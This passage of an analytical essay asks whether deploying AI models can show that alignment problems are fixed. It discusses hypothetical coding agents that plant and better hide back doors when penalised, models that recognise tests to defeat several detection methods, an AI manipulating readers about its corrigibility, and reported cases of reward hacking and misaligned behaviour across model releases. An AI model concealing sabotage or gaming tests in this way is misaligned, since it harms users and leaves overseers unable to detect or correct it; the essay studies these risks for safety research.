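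Deployment cannot reliably show whether training has removed a problem or only hidden it. Suppose a coding agent plants back doors in the code it writes, reviewers find some of them, and the laboratory penalises the agent for each one found. The agent can avoid the penalty by planting fewer back doors or by hiding them better, and the training rewards both. Reports of back doors fall in either case, so the laboratory cannot tell from the reports which has happened.

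Developers may also not know what to look for. The laboratory might check the agent's code for leaked passwords and never think to check for back doors. Wentworth's point also covers mistakes about the goal itself. If developers are wrong about what they want, more training and better measurement will only bring the system closer to the wrong target. Harms imagines an AI that learns to write convincing explanations of how corrigible it is. Its developers would be pleased with the results, even though the AI was manipulating its readers without realising it.

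*Putting up Bumpers* gives the best reply. In it, Anthropic expects about half a dozen largely independent detection methods to catch dangerous misalignment in early human-level systems, though it doesn't trust any one of them alone. To escape detection, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can read, and also tell real opportunities to misbehave from many artificial ones. Anthropic also reported seeing essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough pre-release testing clearly could not have caught.

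Anthropic's record is some evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model that passed every test might still have caused visible trouble after release. But it is weak evidence about hidden failures, since it would not include a failure that neither tests nor users caught.

Using several methods to detect a dangerous model helps less if they tend to fail together. If each of six methods misses the model 30% of the time, independently, all six will miss it about 0.07% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can recognise tests well enough to defeat all six, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Anthropic proposes checking for this by having researchers who know all the methods build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it through undetected. If they succeed, the methods need work. Anthropic concedes that a failed attempt would be only indirect evidence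 of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

In the comments on Harms's essay, he and Wentworth disagree about what anyone can learn from behaviour. Harms compares an AI to a student who keeps passing harder and more varied algebra tests. He thinks it eventually becomes reasonable to conclude that the student knows algebra, even if some doubt remains. He adds that people can also study what an animal wants. If they suspect that a beaver builds dams to stop the sound of running water, they can play that sound through a speaker and see whether the beaver tries to dam the speaker. An imaginary critic in his dialogue objects that an AI, unlike the beaver, might know it is part of an experiment.

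Wentworth thinks, more generally, that when people measure a substitute for something they can't observe directly, they usually misunderstand how the two are related and would often do better to ignore the measurement. He accepts that some fields avoid this problem through market feedback, which works when enough customers can recognise a fault.

This test is useful for judging what deployment can teach. Deployment should teach a laboratory a lot about chatbots that invent a shop's prices, because many customers can recognise that error, but few can recognise a well-hidden back door. Wentworth goes too far if he means that indirect evidence is nearly always worthless, because the laboratory could plant some back doors itself and count how many its reviewers find. Until it does something like this, it will have little idea whether a clean record means that back doors are rare or that its reviewers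 miss them.

### Failures nobody can undo

Laboratories can withdraw a model, and most of the faults described so far did limited damage. OpenAI accepts that this might not always be true, and describes risks ranging from harm to one person up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* starts from the extreme case. If developers build a system that can take over the world and fail to stop it from wanting to, they will not get another chance. A less extreme failure could also be hard to undo. If the coding agent's back doors were in the software of several power companies, withdrawing the agent would not remove them.

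Failures this serious must be much rarer to be acceptable, so it takes many more conversations to show that they are rare enough. Suppose a laboratory expects a model to have a billion conversations and will accept a 10% chance of even one catastrophe. The rate can then be no more than about one in 10 billion. To show this with 95% confidence from use alone, the laboratory would need about 30 billion conversations without a catastrophe, which means exposing people to thirty times as many conversations as it was trying to make safe.

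Aircraft engineers already face safety requirements too strict to verify by testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Supporting that claim would take about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, of operation without failure. Bishop likewise notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing beforehand can't establish a low enough bound on the failure rate of critical systems such as those in aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that even combining several kinds of evidence did not solve the problem for complex software.

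A defender of deployment can reply that laboratories don't need a catastrophe to learn about catastrophes, because lesser failures may have the same cause. If an agent plants a back door in a student's homework project, it does little harm, but investigating it could reveal why the agent plants back doors. The UK AI Security Institute's investigation of Mythos 5 was valuable in this way, since it followed an incident that did no real-world harm.

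The reply works only if minor and severe failures share a cause. An agent that plants back doors carelessly will probably plant some in homework projects. But an agent that plants them to gain power has no reason to put them in homework, where it would risk discovery for no gain. In that case, a laboratory might see no minor failures before a severe one.

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* agrees with Wentworth that losing the ability to iterate is dangerous, but objects that he treats this loss as a fixed fact about the world. Developers can make failures easier to survive by using weaker AI systems that they trust to contain the new one, improving cybersecurity and keeping backups of critical systems. This seems right. A clean record is not enough to justify the next release if a failure would be irreversible, but the laboratory might be able to justify it with the more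 limited claim that the safeguards around the model would keep any failure small. It can test those safeguards without waiting for the model to misbehave.

The essay admits that most of this would require competition between developers to ease considerably, and leaves open how that could happen.

### The step to stronger systems

The main reason to expect lessons from deployment to apply to later models is OpenAI's view that AI progress is continuous. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the current one is a reasonable guide to the next. Similarly, Anthropic expects AI that could do research as well as human experts to differ from today's systems mainly in degree, and argues that similar methods could therefore plausibly align it.

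OpenAI calls insights from earlier models, including those from different training methods, "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also says it is cautious about assuming that current training produces aligned models by default. Even a model of the same ability could therefore behave differently if the laboratory trained it in a new way. Anthropic expects its two key assumptions to start failing once systems become substantially better than people at reasoning. Existing methods may no longer be able to align such systems, and the systems may get around tests in ways no human tester would have thought of.

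*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every technical alignment plan, not only the laboratories', has this weakness. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system before one exists, so everyone has to learn what they can from a world without one. At some point developers will build a system outside the range of their evidence and hope that their solutions still work. Critics of iterative deployment can't avoid this problem by proposing more theory, because theorists also developed their ideas in a world without superintelligence.

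Even when progress is continuous, a small increase in ability can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successive versions of the coding agent could hide a back door from reviewers 10%, 25%, 45% and 60% of the time. If the agent tries only when it is more likely than not to succeed, the first three versions won't plant any, but the fourth will. Deploying the first three would therefore give no warning. A laboratory might discover the problem earlier by testing the third version in a simulation where the reviewers seem careless, provided that the model doesn't realise it is in a simulation.

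*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a plan in which developers first create AI agents comparable to the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then direct them to solve the remaining problems of aligning much stronger systems. Lessons from deployment would then have to hold only until such agents existed. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that companies would be using an untried method to solve a problem of unknown difficulty.

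The first step would be easier than going straight to superintelligence, as the optimists say, but a mistake at that step would be unusually hard to notice because people would be relying on the agents for research they could not easily check. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* says that the handover will probably be gradual and has arguably already started. If so, laboratories at least have a chance to compare the agents' work with people's while people can still judge it.

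Harms attempts a rough estimate of whether a very careful group could iterate its way from a partly corrigible AI to a fully corrigible one. He gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the attempt, 50% that deception would, and 70% that confusion about the goal would. If these are independent, the chance of success is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%

Harms describes this as thinking out loud, and the figures are guesses. The result also depends on assuming that the dangers are independent. A group careful enough to catch deception might also be better at avoiding confusion, and if the dangers overlapped completely, the same guesses would give a 30% chance of success. Harms and Wentworth both expect the approach to fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance. Harms has the stronger argument on that point, because nothing in Wentworth's list shows that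 success is impossible. Still, showing that failure is uncertain does not justify relying on success.

### Many settings at one level of ability

Action researchers have long faced a similar complaint, that a study of one organisation reveals little about others. Holwell answers it with "themes", the broad and lasting questions that researchers carry from one project to the next. No single project is likely to settle a theme, but each can add to what earlier ones found. She also borrows the idea of a critical mass of sites from other action researchers. If several projects in different places lead to similar conclusions, there is more reason to think they hold elsewhere. In the health service programme, for instance, separate projects all pointed to the importance of general practitioners' changed role.

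A laboratory could study sycophancy in the same model across medical advice, school tutoring and business planning, in several languages. If a change in training reduced sycophancy in all of these settings, the laboratory would have good evidence that the effect wasn't specific to one kind of conversation.

Showing that a change works across many deployment settings would not show that it works in a stronger model. An engineer who drives a small car over a hundred bridges learns a lot about those bridges, but not whether they can carry a lorry. In Holwell's programme, the relevant differences were between sites, because the researchers wanted to know about other parts of the same health service. For transfer to stronger AI, the relevant difference is the model's ability, which is the same in every setting.

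When a laboratory tests the lesson across levels of ability, each model counts as one observation, and there are few models. Suppose a fix works in five successive releases. The exact version of the rule for clean records gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, on the chance that the fix fails in the next release. Even this bound assumes that the next release resembles the earlier five. A billion conversations with each model would make the laboratory surer that the fix worked in those five, but would not lower the bound.

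### Evidence about transfer

Few studies seem to have directly tested whether an alignment lesson held across several generations of models. Williams and colleagues came fairly close by using the same graders on real conversations with four successive OpenAI models. The table gives some of the rates they observed, per 100,000 replies.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
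| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Help with non-violent wrongdoing fell with every release, as we would expect if OpenAI's lessons were accumulating. Hateful content rose, fell by half, and then rose again. Calculator hacking followed a similar pattern. According to OpenAI, its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in these comparisons. The rate was much lower in GPT-5.2, then more than tripled in GPT-5.4.

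An improvement in one model therefore doesn't guarantee the same improvement in the next. But the figures can't show whether any particular lesson failed, because the study doesn't report what OpenAI did about each fault between releases, and the mix of conversations changed. All four models date from August 2025 to March 2026, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

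Two other findings count against assuming that alignment carries over from one model to the next. In OpenAI's pre-release simulation of its staff's coding work, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so anyone who had studied only those models would have underestimated how often Mythos 5 would do this. Later Anthropic models behaved better, though perhaps partly because they recognised the tests.

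A laboratory could get better evidence by writing down a lesson from one model and predicting how well it will hold in the next. Suppose it finds that a new kind of training example reduces back doors by 80%. It could train two versions of the next model, with and without those examples, and run the same tests on both. It would need to repeat this for several generations and publish the failures along with the successes. Training two versions of a very large model would be expensive, but the laboratory could train the second one only partly, or start with a series of smaller models.

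*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* similarly suggests that theories should first work on past models, and so build up a record of good predictions. A laboratory could derive a theory from its weakest models alone and see whether it predicts how the stronger ones behaved. Researchers could run this test now, but it is less convincing than predicting the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet, because they may let what they already know about the stronger models influence the theory.

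The size of the effect matters as much as whether there is one. If the training examples reduced back doors by 80% in one generation, 60% in the next and 40% in the one after, the laboratory could truthfully report that they had worked three times in a row, but anyone who saw the figures would expect the training examples to be much less effective in the fourth generation.
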